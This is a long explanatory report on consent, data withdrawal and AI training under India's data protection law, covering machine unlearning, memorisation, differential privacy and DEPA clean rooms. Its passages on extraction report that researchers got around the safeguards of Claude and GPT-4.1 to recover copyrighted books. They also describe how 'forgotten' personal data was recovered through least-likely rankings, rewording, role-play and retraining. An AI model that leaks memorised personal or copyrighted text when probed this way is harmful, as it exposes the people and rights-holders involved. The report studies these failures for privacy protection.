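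Ren (2026), in *Consent as Continuing Governance*, ran a small experiment to test whether current AI systems can apply such permissions. Ren gave five commercial systems from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and Moonshot AI a picture of Ren, a fictional company's request to use it, and a record stating whether Ren had agreed. In most runs the instructions included a rule that any use of a real person's likeness needs valid permission for that purpose, and the system had to allow the use, block it or ask for verification. Ren did 1,014 runs in late November 2026, repeating each combination three times.

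Ren also varied the picture. One version was a photograph, and another was a still recognisable portrait of Ren that an AI system had generated from it. Some runs added a note stating whether a camera or an AI system had made the picture. The table shows the main results when the rule was in the instructions.

| Permission record | Note on the picture's origin | Uses allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Valid for this use | None | 60 of 60 |
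| Missing, refused, withdrawn, for another purpose, or only a claim of verbal consent | None | 0 of 300 |
| Missing | Included | 5 of 30 |
| Missing | Included, and naming the company as the file's copyright owner | 8 of 30 |
| Refused | Included | 0 of 30 |

The systems read the permission records almost perfectly. All 13 mistakes involved the AI-generated portrait. Each time, the system said that the rule did not apply because the picture was AI-generated and so showed no real person. Of the five systems, only Anthropic's never made this mistake. Nine of the 13 mistaken answers also stated that the use was not authorised.

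When Ren left out the rule and asked for an advertising brief, the systems wrote one without valid permission in 12 of 75 runs. Nine of these briefs came from OpenAI's system, which warned about the missing permission each time. No system wrote one when the record showed a refusal or a withdrawal.

The experiment shows that the mistake happens, but it can't show how often. The numbers are small and come from one person's face. The systems also read typed records rather than querying a real registry, and made decisions or wrote briefs rather than generating images. Ren is involved in a commercial project on licensing artists' likenesses and could benefit if companies adopt such controls.

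The registry that Hutiri and colleagues propose treats a missing entry as a refusal, but a missing record was the only case in which the systems wrongly allowed a use under the rule. An explicit refusal stopped them every time. The registry could return "refused" instead of an empty result when it finds no entry, or leave the final decision to ordinary software that blocks anything without a valid permission. Either change would still depend on the first agent recognising that the picture shows a real person and working out who she is.

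## What withdrawal can mean after a model has been trained

Suppose the shopkeeper agrees, through her consent manager, to let the software company train its loan model on her bank statement. The company finishes the model in July 2027. In September she withdraws her consent, and the consent manager tells the company.

When a person withdraws consent, India's Act requires the company to stop processing her data and erase it. Neither these provisions nor MeitY's Rules mention trained models. Her withdrawal could mean five different things for the company, from closing a data feed to rebuilding its product. A consent manager can't order the company to do any of these, because the company's duty to act comes from the Act.

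| What the company would have to do | What a consent manager could do | Could it check? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop collecting her data | Pass on the withdrawal, and refuse to carry more data if the data goes through it | Yes, if it carries the data |
| Delete the stored statement | Pass on the withdrawal | No |
| Leave the statement out of the next training run | Pass on the withdrawal with the identifier of her consent | Only if the company had to report which consents it used for each run |
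| Remove the statement's influence from the current model | Pass on the withdrawal, though the law may not require this step | No |
| Block outputs that reveal her data | Pass on the withdrawal, though the law may not require this step | Barely, because it would have to know what to look for |

Deleting the stored data is the most literal reading of the duty to erase, and it suits companies best. Kawale and Aryan (2025), in *Training AI models using data may need a rethink*, report that Indian industry experts think a company can delete a finished model's training data without making the model less effective. Ashok Hariharan, head of the identity-checking company IDfy, told them that the stored data was more of a problem than the model, because copies often remain in the systems developers use during training.

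Even ordinary deletion needs some supervision. In 2025, 32 European regulators examined how organisations handle erasure requests and found problems at some of them, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC welcomes publication of EDPB CEF implementation report* (2026). McCann FitzGerald's *Delete and Disclose* reports that 764 organisations answered the regulators' questionnaire and that many had good practices.

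If the company trains its next model from scratch, it can exclude her statement at little cost by dropping the file first. If it replaced its loan model every three months, the version in use would be free of her data by the end of the year. But developers often save money by continuing from the old model's weights, and then her data still influences the new model.

Blocking outputs matters mainly for chatbots and other models that generate text or images. The loan model produces only a score, so nobody could ask it for her bank balance.

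### Why one record affects the whole model

Each training step changes the weights by the rule *w*(new) = *w*(old) − *ηg*. Here *g* is the direction in which the error on the current batch of records grows fastest, and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. If the shopkeeper's statement is in the batch at step 1,000, it slightly changes a great many weights.

The company could in principle save her contribution to that step and subtract it later. But step 1,001 started from the changed weights, so the correction it calculated from other people's statements was slightly different, and so was every later correction. By the end of training, much of her effect on the model has come through other people's data, and subtracting her own contribution would not undo that effect.

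*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) gives this as one of several reasons why deletion is hard. Another is that training involves chance. Developers shuffle the records and split the work between machines, so two runs on the same data produce different weights, and there is no single model trained without her data to compare with the real one. The paper therefore counts a record as unlearned if the unlearning method produces the same models, with the same probabilities, as training without the record would have.

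Under this definition, inspecting the finished model can't prove that the company removed her statement, because the same weights could have come from a dataset with or without it. The proof has to come from records of how the company produced the model, and a consent manager doesn't have those.

### What people can get back out of a model

A record can influence a model even if no one can recover that record from the model. Researchers use "memorisation" to mean that a model has stored a specific passage or detail, and "extraction" to mean that someone has got the model to reproduce it.

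A model that correctly continues a passage from its training data hasn't necessarily memorised it, because a good model can also guess. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured the difference with OLMo 2, a language model whose training data is public. They gave it the beginnings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and of 5,000 newer passages. It continued 7.5% of the training passages correctly for ten tokens, compared with an estimated guessing rate of 1.8% based on the newer passages. Over 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

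Popular books, which often appear many times in training data, are much easier to extract. Cooper and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. A model can therefore hold far more text than anyone could practically extract.

The safeguards in commercial products reduce extraction but don't prevent it. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but not those of Gemini and Grok. Most of their attempts on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10%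 or less, and all four models are now out of date.

For personal details, repetition also seems to matter most. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) further trained four small language models on data containing email addresses and phone numbers. In one experiment with a Google model, they varied how often the same 50 details appeared in that data, then gave the model the text that came just before each one.

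| Times each detail appeared in training | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 36% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 95% |
| 50 | 98% |

The other models needed more repetition, and one revealed fewer than half of its details even at 50 repetitions. Noor and colleagues recovered nothing from models trained with differential privacy, a limit on each record's influence that a developer has to set in advance. They also found that standard statistical tests for memorisation poorly predicted which details would be recovered. A developer therefore can't safely use these tests to decide which withdrawals to ignore.

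Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, think that earlier studies exaggerated the danger of models memorizing personal data. They tested three older multilingual models in 32 languages and found that most of the successful attempts to recover it relied on hints in the prompt. A model might guess an email address from its owner's name, or a phone number from a fax number that differed by a digit or two. Without these hints, recovery fell to almost nothing.

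These findings are reasonably consistent, since Luo and colleagues looked at details scattered across the web, while Noor and colleagues deliberately repeated theirs and knew the exact text around them. A single statement among millions would probably be very hard to recover. But if a company trained a customer service bot on 40 of the shopkeeper's emails, each ending with her phone number, the bot could well output the number.

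### Retraining one shard at a time

The surest way to remove a record from a model is to delete it from the training data and train again. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a version that takes less computation, but a company has to adopt it before training begins. The company divides its data into parts called shards and trains a separate model on each, with no information shared between the models. It then combines the models' outputs by vote to produce each answer.

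Suppose the software company has a million statements, one per customer, and splits them into 100 shards of 10,000. The shopkeeper's statement is in one shard, so it affected only one of the 100 models. When she withdraws, the company retrains that model on the other 9,999 statements, about 1% of the work of training the whole system.

The saving shrinks quickly as withdrawals add up. If 100 customers withdraw and their statements are spread at random across the 100 shards, the chance that a given shard contains none of them is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The company should therefore expect to retrain about 63 shards. For *N* records in *S* shards and *K* withdrawals, Bourtoule and colleagues give the expected number of records to retrain on as *N*(1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*K*) − *K*, which is about 634,000 here.

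| Withdrawals handled together | Share of 100 shards to retrain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

Bourtoule and colleagues found that splitting training data into shards, so that only the shards containing withdrawn data need retraining, stops saving time once there are about three withdrawals per shard. Whether the method saves time therefore depends on how many people withdraw and how long the company may wait before acting.

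If 1% of the million customers withdrew each year, about 27 would do so each day. Retraining every night would then mean redoing roughly a quarter of the system each time, or nearly 90 full trainings a year. If the company retrained monthly instead, it would need only 12 full trainings a year. But each month's 830 or so withdrawals would affect practically every shard, so sharding would save almost no computation, and the shopkeeper's data could stay in the system for a month after withdrawal. The Act's "reasonable time" might allow that delay.

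Bourtoule and colleagues expected far fewer requests, on the order of one for every million records, based on figures from Google. That seems too low for a system meant to make withdrawal easy. Consents also expire. In Australia, half of the arrangements active in 2023 had ended by the end of the year. If the company had to remove people's influence when their consent ended, turnover like that would wipe out the benefit of sharding.

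Sharding can also make a model less accurate, because each part learns from less data. In the original experiments, using 20 shards reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points on simple tasks, but by about 19 points on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026) reports that going from 5 shards to 200 reduced accuracy by 1.4 to 2.2 points on three modest datasets, one of them made up of census records. Retraining a shard took a few seconds at most. A loan model's training data, which consists of rows of figures, is much more like these datasets than like ImageNet.

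Placing records that people are likely to delete together in the same shard can reduce the number of shards a request affects, but it may not save much time. S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *IDSISA* with requests that each covered many records. A typical request affected two to five of ten shards, compared with eight or nine when they placed the records at random. The total time ranged from 6.7% less to 6.4% more, depending on the model. A company would also have to guess who is likely to withdraw, and Bourtoule and colleagues warned that grouping people this way could make the model less fair to them.

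Sharding works poorly for large language models. A model that learned from 1% of the web would be much weaker, and the company would have to run all 100 models to answer one question. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) calls sharding impractical for large language models because of the resources needed to store, retrain and run the separate models. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, says researchers have turned to approximate methods because of this dilemma.

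### Adjusting a model that already exists

Approximate unlearning changes a finished model instead of training a new one. A common method reverses the usual training step, adjusting the weights to increase the model's error on the records to be forgotten. It usually also trains on other data to keep the model useful. This takes a small fraction of the computation needed for retraining, but it doesn't guarantee that the information is gone.

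In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested five methods for making a model forget personal data. They invented 400 people, trained a model to memorise their birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers, and then tried to make it forget some of this data. After one method, the model answered questions about the forgotten postcodes with nonsense. But by always picking the letter or digit that the model ranked least likely, they recovered up to 97% of the postcodes.

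The method had pushed the right answers to the bottom of the ranking without removing them. An ordinary chatbot user can't see that ranking, so recovering the answers would take a copy of the model or privileged access to it. A company's own staff would have that, as would anyone who downloaded an openly released model.

Other tests expose different failures. A model that passes the standard questions may still reveal the information when someone rewords the questions or asks it to play a role, according to *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026). Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that compressing a model to make it cheaper to run could also undo the forgetting. On average, models that had kept 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget showed 83% after compression. Hu and colleagues found that compression recovered little of the personal data in their tests, so a method can pass one test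 and fail another.

Relearning is probably the most worrying test for a company that keeps updating its model. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger made models forget a set of unrelated facts, then taught them some of those facts again. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the facts that had not been retaught, which should not have happened if those facts had really been removed. In work published in 2025, Virginia Smith's group at Carnegie Mellon University made a model forget the Harry Potter books, then briefly trained it on general information about Harry Potter. The model then produced passages from the books word for word.

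The software company could therefore make its model "forget" the shopkeeper in September, then unintentionally bring back some of her influence by training it on new customers' records in October.

A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and filter the model's output. This is quick, but a filter has to recognise what it is blocking, so the company must keep a list of the people who asked it to forget them. Blocking a name also affects other people who share it. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-response whenever it was about to write "David Mayer", a name many people have. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake.

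### Whether unlearning is really unsolved

The volunteer group iSPIRT, which helped design DEPA, cites these difficulties to argue that consent alone can't protect people whose data trains AI. iSPIRT's *DEPA is India’s structural response to AI’s prevailing political economy* says that a record's influence is "permanently diffused across billions of parameters" and that unlearning is an unsolved problem unless a company retrains the entire model, at a cost of millions of dollars.

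This claim is about right for a large language model not designed for deletion, because approximate deletion methods keep failing tests and exact ones require preparation before training. It is too strong for AI models in general.

Many models take little time and computing power to train. A company could retrain a loan model overnight, without splitting the training data into shards, and leave out the data of everyone who had withdrawn consent that day. Consent managers are more likely to handle data for models like this than for a large chatbot trained on the open web.

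A company can also keep personal data out of the expensive part of training by starting from a general model trained on other data and using its customers' records only in a short final stage, which is cheaper to redo. Bourtoule and colleagues tried this with images. Splitting the data for the final stage into ten shards lowered accuracy by about four points on the strictest measure.

Even a large model can allow exact deletion if its developer keeps detailed enough training logs. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes a method for language models with billions of parameters. The developer logs the order of the data and every random choice, then replays the run without the deleted record, which produces the same model as if the record had never been included. The replay can start from a copy of the model saved before the record was first used, so the developer has to repeat more training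 the earlier that was, and almost all of it if the record was used on the first day.

iSPIRT also has its own alternative to promote, which relies partly on differential privacy. As Bourtoule and colleagues point out, this limits a record's influence but can't reduce it to zero, because the model would then learn nothing. It makes withdrawal less important without making it possible.

Copies of a model are a harder problem than the mathematics. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) agrees with iSPIRT about retraining and adds that companies using a model often have no access to the data behind it. If the software company retrained its model without the shopkeeper's data, a lender that had installed the July version would still have it. The consent manager would not know about that lender, because the lender would have received the model but not her data.

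### Whether the model itself contains personal data

The duty to erase covers personal data, so a company has to remove someone from a model only if the model counts as their personal data. European regulators disagree on whether it does. The Hamburg data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a large language model does not store personal data, so people's rights apply to the model's inputs and outputs.

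The European Data Protection Board took a middle position in December 2024. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of identifying people or extracting their data from it, by any means someone is reasonably likely to use, is insignificant. The developer must be able to show this. Whether a model qualifies therefore depends on the kind of evidence that Noor and Luo collected. A bot that gives out the phone number that appeared 40 times in its training data would fail, while a loan model that returns only a score might pass.

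In November 2025, a Munich court ruled in GEMA v. OpenAI, a copyright case about song lyrics, that memorisation in a model's weights can itself be an infringing copy. Ahmed and colleagues noted that the ruling was under appeal.

France's regulator, the CNIL, advises developers to retrain a model that contains personal data when that is not disproportionate. It accepts effective output filters as a fallback. It prefers general rules against revealing personal data over a blacklist of people who have complained, which avoids the problem with names. A French company could therefore meet a request by blocking outputs if it had good reasons for not retraining the model.

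Regulators also try to keep data out of models in the first place. The Irish Data Protection Commission advises technology companies on AI products before launch. Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI* reports that several of these companies have committed not to train on private emails and messages in Europe.

### Orders to delete models

Regulators have occasionally gone further and ordered a company to destroy a model, the US Federal Trade Commission most often. In 2019 the Commission ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete the Facebook data it had obtained by deception, along with any algorithms derived from that data. Its 2021 order against Everalbum, which made a photo storage app, is closer to the shopkeeper's case. The Commission alleged that Everalbum had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition and had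 kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the photos and the models it had built with them, and confirm this in a sworn statement.

In 2022 the Commission ordered WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms because the company had collected children's data without their parents' permission. In 2023 it gave the pharmacy chain Rite Aid a similar order because the chain's facial recognition had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

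A South Korean order from January 2025 involved a model much like the software company's. The payment service Kakao Pay had sent data on about 40 million users to Alipay, which used it to build a model that scored how likely people were to run short of money for their purchases. The users had not consented. Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined Kakao Pay and ordered Alipay to destroy the scoring model.

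In all these cases the regulator objected to how the company had obtained or used the data. There is no well-known case of a regulator ordering a company to destroy a model because someone withdrew valid consent. The European Data Protection Board considers that regulators may order a company to delete a model developed with unlawfully processed data, but only if that is proportionate. Deleting a model because one of a million customers withdrew consent would hardly be proportionate.

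India's Data Protection Board will be able to give companies binding directions after a hearing, and these might include an order to destroy a model. The Board would have a strong case against a company that had trained on bank statements without asking. The shopkeeper's case is weaker because she had agreed to the training when it happened. Unless the Board decides that running the model means processing her data, the company could probably delete her file, leave her data out of the next version and keep selling the current one.

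## Training on data without handing it over

Removing a person's data from a model is hard partly because the developer had the data to begin with. The designers of DEPA now propose an arrangement in which the developer never gets a readable copy of the data and no single record can change the model much. iSPIRT prepared the draft proposal, the DEPA for AI Training Handbook, with MeitY, which published it on 30 October 2026.

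*India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that the draft framework aims to let startups, researchers and companies train models on data that hospitals, banks and public agencies now keep to themselves. The draft estimates that this could add $500 billion to India's GDP by 2030. It also cites a credit gap of 20 to 25 trillion rupees among small businesses. NITI Aayog used the same range in 2020 to argue for Account Aggregators, so either nobody has updated the estimate or the gap has barely narrowed after five years of the network. *India's DEPA Framework* (Abrar, 2026) reports plans for pilots in finance and health care.

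Removing names from the data would be simpler, but the Handbook rejects this because of "re-identification risks and utility loss". Even without her name, the shopkeeper's bank statement lists the rent she pays on the third of each month and her payments to a particular wholesaler, who could probably identify her from it. If the bank blurred those details, the statement would be much less useful for predicting whether she will repay a loan.

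### From the bank's files to a finished model

The Handbook's design combines a data exchange platform, electronic contracts, a secure data environment and differential privacy. iSPIRT has published working code for most of this, and its guide *COVID predictive modelling* describes a hypothetical case in which three health bodies supply data to one developer. The same steps would apply if the software company wanted to train its loan model on statements from three banks.

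First, each bank de-identifies its statements. The demo software later joins the three datasets, so they need a shared identifier that links each person's records. Because the data still carries this identifier when it leaves the bank, it is pseudonymised rather than anonymous. The software appears to drop the identifier after the join.

The banks and the company then sign an electronic contract and register it with a contract service, which gives it a number. The contract identifies the datasets, the encryption keys that protect them and where the banks keep those keys. In iSPIRT's wider design, it also sets the permitted purposes, the privacy protections and the payment.

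Next, each bank encrypts its dataset and uploads it to cloud storage. The bank puts the key in a digital vault and sets a policy for which software may receive it. The company encrypts its untrained model the same way, so the banks can't copy its work.

The training happens in a data clean room, which mainly has to stop data from getting out. The privacy think tank FPF (2024) traces the name to chip factories, where a speck of dust can ruin a silicon wafer. A data clean room relies on a feature of recent processors that keeps a program's memory encrypted while the program runs, so even the cloud company operating the server can't read it.

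Before the vault releases any keys, a process called attestation verifies which software the clean room has loaded. The processor computes a hash of that software and signs it with a secret built into the chip. If anyone had changed a line of the software, the hash would be different. In the demo, a Microsoft service checks the signed report and issues a token, and the vault releases the banks' keys only if the token matches their policy.

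The clean room then decrypts the data, joins it, trains the model and saves the result in an encrypted file that only the company can open. Only the model and the logs are supposed to leave the clean room. iSPIRT wants the contracts, attestations and other records on a shared ledger that auditors can check.

iSPIRT describes this as computation travelling to the data, which is a little misleading. In its own demo, the data travels to a cloud server in encrypted form. What stays with the bank is the key, and this gives it a kind of control that an Account Aggregator can't offer. A lender that promises only to view a statement can still keep it, whereas the software company never has a readable statement to keep.

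### What the hardware can and can't prove

Attestation shows which software is running but not whether it is any good. If the approved training program let a model memorise account numbers, the hash would still match and the vault would release the keys. So someone has to review the program before the banks approve it.

In the demo, the developer supplies a settings file when it starts the clean room, and that file includes the differential privacy limits. The banks would also have to make sure that the contract or the key policy fixed those limits, or the company could loosen them.

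Training logs can also leak personal information. The demo prints the model's error after each pass through the data, and it is set up to report accuracy on records that the training didn't use. Both figures are calculated directly from people's records, and the noise that protects the model doesn't protect them, so the software would need to add noise to them separately.

In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on the hardware itself that uses equipment costing under $1,000 to intercept traffic between a processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD servers, which would let an attacker forge the proof that a clean room is genuine. The attack requires physical access to the server, and both manufacturers treat physical attacks as outside the feature's scope. That exclusion is reasonable if the attacker would have to break into a data centre,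 but less reassuring if the company that wants the data also runs the server.

The system is also still a work in progress, and iSPIRT's *DEPA for Training*, the front page of its code, warns against using it in production. The system's demos include a credit model trained on six datasets from four providers, which is close to the software company's case.

### What differential privacy promises

Even a perfect clean room would release a model, and models can reveal their training data. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the released model.

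The definition compares two datasets. *D* includes the shopkeeper's record and *D*′ is identical except that her record is missing. Call the training process *M*. Because training involves chance, *M* could produce many different models from either dataset. Let *S* be any set of possible results, such as all the models that would quote her an interest rate above 20%. The process is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every *S*,

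Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

and if the same is true with *D* and *D*′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) caps how much one record can multiply the probability of any result. The number δ (delta) allows a small exception.

Leaving δ aside, ε = 1 gives a factor of about 2.7. If there was a 1% chance of a model that quoted her more than 20% without her record, the chance with it is at most 2.7%. At ε = 8 the factor is about 2,981, and multiplying 1% by that gives an impossible probability, so the formula hardly limits anything. (The swapped version still caps the chance just below 100%.)

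The definition also limits what someone can learn by studying the model. Suppose an attacker knows everyone else's records and thinks there is a 50% chance that the shopkeeper's record was in the training data. The last column shows how sure the attacker could become.

| ε | Factor e^ε | A 1% chance can rise to at most | A 50% guess can rise to at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
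| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 3 | 20 | 20% | 95% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

These are worst cases, and real attackers usually achieve much less. Noor and colleagues, for example, recovered nothing from models trained with differential privacy. A model with ε = 8 may therefore be quite safe in practice, but the mathematics no longer guarantees it.

A process that independently publishes each record in full with probability δ satisfies the definition of differential privacy even with ε = 0, because any one person's record affects the output only with probability δ. iSPIRT's Covid demo uses ε = 1, δ = 0.01 and a sample size of 60,000. With that δ, the definition would permit a process that published about 600 people's complete records. The usual advice is to keep δ well below one divided by the number of records, which here is about 0.000017.

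The demo's training method doesn't publish records at random, and iSPIRT offers the settings only as an illustration. But if a contract copied those settings, few hospital administrators would notice that it guaranteed much less privacy than "ε = 1" suggests.

### People with many records

The shopkeeper gets the protection in the table only if the dataset contains one record about her. If the banks treat each monthly statement as a separate record, a year of data contains twelve records about her. A guarantee of ε = 1 per record then becomes ε = 12 for her, a factor of about 163,000, and the δ term grows too. Someone who opened an account last month has only one record, so their factor is still 2.7.

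The solution is to treat everything about one person as a single record and limit that record's effect on the model. This is hard because the software has to know which data belongs to the same person. Three banks would need a shared code for each customer, which would make the data easier to trace back to her. It would be even harder to group data about someone who appears in a dataset only because another person mentioned her.

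Google's VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model released in September 2025, is an example of the problem. Google trained it with ε = 2, but the protected unit was a sequence of 1,024 tokens, roughly a page or two of text. A fact was well protected if it appeared in one sequence, but not if it appeared in hundreds.

Differential privacy also doesn't hide patterns that many people share. If shops whose deposits fall in July often miss payments in September, the model is supposed to learn that pattern, and the lender will apply it to the shopkeeper whether or not her record was in the training data.

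### How training meets the limit, and what it costs

Private training keeps the ordinary update rule but changes *g*, the combined correction from a batch of records. It shrinks any record's correction that is larger than a fixed size *C*, which limits how much an unusual record can affect the update. It then adds random noise in proportion to *C*, which makes it hard to tell whether any particular correction was included. The Covid demo sets *C* to 0.1.

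Every training step uses the data again and uses up some of the allowed ε, which is why people call ε a privacy budget. A developer who trains for longer or adds less noise must accept a larger ε.

The budget also has to be shared across all models trained on the same data. If two companies each train a model on the same statements with ε = 1, the combined limit for someone who has both models is ε = 2. With ten such models it is ε = 10, a factor of about 22,000. More careful accounting gives a lower total for a long series of models, but the total still rises with each one. iSPIRT proposes recording on the shared ledger how much of the budget has been spent. A bank that enforced its budget would eventually have to refuse all further training on those records, even for a project far more valuable than the earlier ones.

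A separate ledger for each dataset would not show the total exposure of someone who appears in several. The shopkeeper might have accounts at two banks, file tax returns and have hospital records. To add up her exposure, somebody would have to recognise her in all four datasets, which de-identification is meant to prevent.

The noise also makes models less accurate, especially for small groups. Suppose the banks publish how many shops in each area missed a loan payment, with random noise that averages 1/ε in size. At ε = 1, the typical error is one shop. If 400 of a city's 10,000 shops missed a payment, that error barely changes the 4% rate. In a village where three of 12 shops did, it changes the rate from 25% to 17% or 33%. At ε = 0.1, the typical error is ten shops, which makes the village figure useless.

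Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues found in 2019 that differential privacy also reduced the accuracy of trained models more for groups with little data than for groups with a lot. Supporters justify the project partly by the credit gap among small businesses, but the model would judge the borrowers with the thinnest records least accurately.

Differential privacy has considerably reduced the quality of large language models. Google judged VaultGemma, which was trained with it, to be about as capable as models trained without it some five years earlier. A loan model is much smaller and learns from columns of figures, so it should lose less quality with data from a few million customers.

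### Two million yes-or-no answers

iSPIRT reports only one production use, of a related system that runs finished programs on personal data instead of training new ones. iSPIRT's *DEPA Private Inferencing* describes a connection between a large commercial bank and a fintech company, both unnamed. The fintech wants to know whether one of its customers already has an account at the bank.

Normally the fintech would have to send the bank her phone number and tax number, or the bank would have to hand over its customer list. Here, the fintech instead encrypts her details and sends them to a clean room that already contains the list. The software looks for a match and returns yes or no. It can't keep anything between queries, and the bank can't see whom the fintech asked about.

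Samyog, a non-profit set up for the purpose, manages the keys. Its system releases a key only after the clean room proves that it is running software Samyog has approved. The key system runs in protected hardware, so Samyog's staff can't read the keys. Everyone still has to trust Samyog's judgement about which software to approve.

The system answered more than two million queries in its first two weeks, 99% of them in less than a tenth of a second. This is good evidence that clean rooms are fast and reliable enough for everyday banking, but weak evidence for anything else in the Handbook. The system looked up phone numbers in a list, which doesn't need an AI model, and it trained nothing. iSPIRT reports no independent test of the system's security.

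The bank may host the clean room. iSPIRT says the bank still couldn't see the data, but a dishonest bank would have physical access to the server, which the TEE.fail attack requires. A fintech might reasonably prefer a server that neither company controls.

The customer now has better protection from the bank, but the fintech still learns where she banks. It could also check phone numbers that don't belong to its customers, unless someone limits the queries. Differential privacy doesn't help, because a useful answer about one person has to depend on her data.

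iSPIRT suggests that the arrangement could spare the bank much of the work of managing consent, since the bank never gets her data. The law might not agree. The Act's definition of a data fiduciary doesn't require the company to see the data. The EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that a company could be jointly responsible for processing without having access to the data. An Indian bank that helped decide what the clean room does might well be in the same position.

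### Where consent comes in

In the private-inference design, consent works much as it does with an Account Aggregator, except that the clean room makes it harder for the company to use the data for anything else. iSPIRT says a person may give consent through an aggregator or in some other way. If the shopkeeper's second bank used this system to assess her loan application, it would get a score without ever seeing her statement, so her consent would actually limit how the bank could use the statement.

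Business Standard describes the training design as separate from the consented sharing of individual data, because it deals with de-identified records in bulk. The Covid guide has no step in which a health body checks whether each patient agreed. The banks and the software company sign the contract, but the shopkeeper doesn't.

A bank that strips names from statements and uploads them is processing personal data, so it needs consent or another legal basis even if the software has no consent step. The statements probably remain personal data inside the clean room if a code still links them to customers. iSPIRT itself accepts that the design can't replace consent where the law requires it.

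Many providers could try to avoid the requirement. The Act's research exemption might cover a group of hospitals studying tuberculosis, for example. Public agencies have more room to avoid it. Anandan (2026) points out in *India's GDPR-Inspired Privacy Law Leaves State Power Unchecked* that the state doesn't need consent to deliver benefits or to carry out any function under any law. An agency might argue that helping to train a model is part of such a function. Much of the data could therefore reach clean rooms without the consent of the people it describes.

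In one of iSPIRT's examples, three drug companies have each run small trials of treatments for the same rare disease and want to train a model on all the results. The patients consented only to the company that ran their own trial, and many can no longer be contacted. iSPIRT lists this as a barrier and proposes the clean room as the solution. The clean room would stop the companies from reading each other's patient files, which is probably what most patients would worry about. But it can't extend the patients' consent, so the companies would still need a legal basis such as the research exemption.

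The design could fairly easily include a consent manager. Before encrypting its dataset, a bank could check each customer's permission and leave out anyone who had refused. If the shopkeeper later withdrew her consent, the bank could upload a new dataset without her statement and destroy the key to the old one. Any copy of the old dataset in cloud storage would then be unreadable, so no new training run could use it.

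This would be a stronger form of withdrawal than she has now with a lender, which keeps its copy. Destroying the key wouldn't change any model the company had already trained, but differential privacy would at least limit her data's influence on it.

### The dispute over the Handbook

According to iSPIRT, critics make two main objections. The first is that the design benefits institutions and model builders but leaves out the people whose data it uses. The second is that it isn't new. Critics cite Findata, the health data agency Finland has had since 2019; the secure data environments England's health service announced in 2022; and a brain tumour model that a team led by Penn Medicine trained that same year across many hospitals without pooling their scans.

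On the first point, iSPIRT replies that consent is "permission, not protection". People have clicked "I agree" on services that then trained models on their words, and researchers have extracted names and phone numbers from such models. iSPIRT adds that asking every patient for consent can distort a dataset, as happened with a Canadian stroke registry. It also says that data collaboratives, which would negotiate for many people at once, could get them a share of the value.

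iSPIRT is right that consent didn't prevent those leaks, and that differential privacy with a small ε would have done more. But its reply deals with only one of the reasons a person might object. The shopkeeper may not fear that anyone will read her statement. She may just not want to help build a model that sets prices by how desperate a borrower is. Differential privacy can't help with that, because the model would be equally harmful without her record. Consent would at least let her refuse to take part.

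The promised share of the value is also uncertain. iSPIRT says the system "can" support royalties and priority care for the hospitals and communities that supply the data, but it also says the infrastructure won't impose a particular business model. A bank could sign a contract, take the payment and pass on nothing to its customers. The critics are right about the current design, although future contracts could give individuals a larger role.

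In Britain, keeping health records in a secure environment hasn't settled the argument about patients' choices. The campaign group medConfidential supports controlled research environments, but its *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) complains that researchers are working around patients' choices instead of honouring them. It also says that a flagship project claimed, without evidence, that a model trained on patient records was a success.

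iSPIRT answers the question of novelty by pointing to India's identity and payment systems, which relied on existing biometrics and QR codes but gave everyone a common standard to use. It says that the 71 institutions in the Penn Medicine project spent years negotiating legal agreements and connecting their systems, and that cloud companies now sign individual deals worth $200 million to run models in their own closed clean rooms. A standard contract and a standard clean room could save most of that effort.

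This answers the objection well, though the objection is fairly weak. Microsoft (2022) called clean rooms the "next evolution of DEPA" in a set of slides, so the idea is at least four years old, but its age matters little to a hospital that wants to use it. Account Aggregators also used familiar technology, and their common standard let lenders connect to many banks at once. Whether the same will happen with training is unknown until the pilots run. Training contracts are likely to vary more than requests for a bank statement, since each one has to settle the purpose, the privacy budget, the payment and who owns the model.

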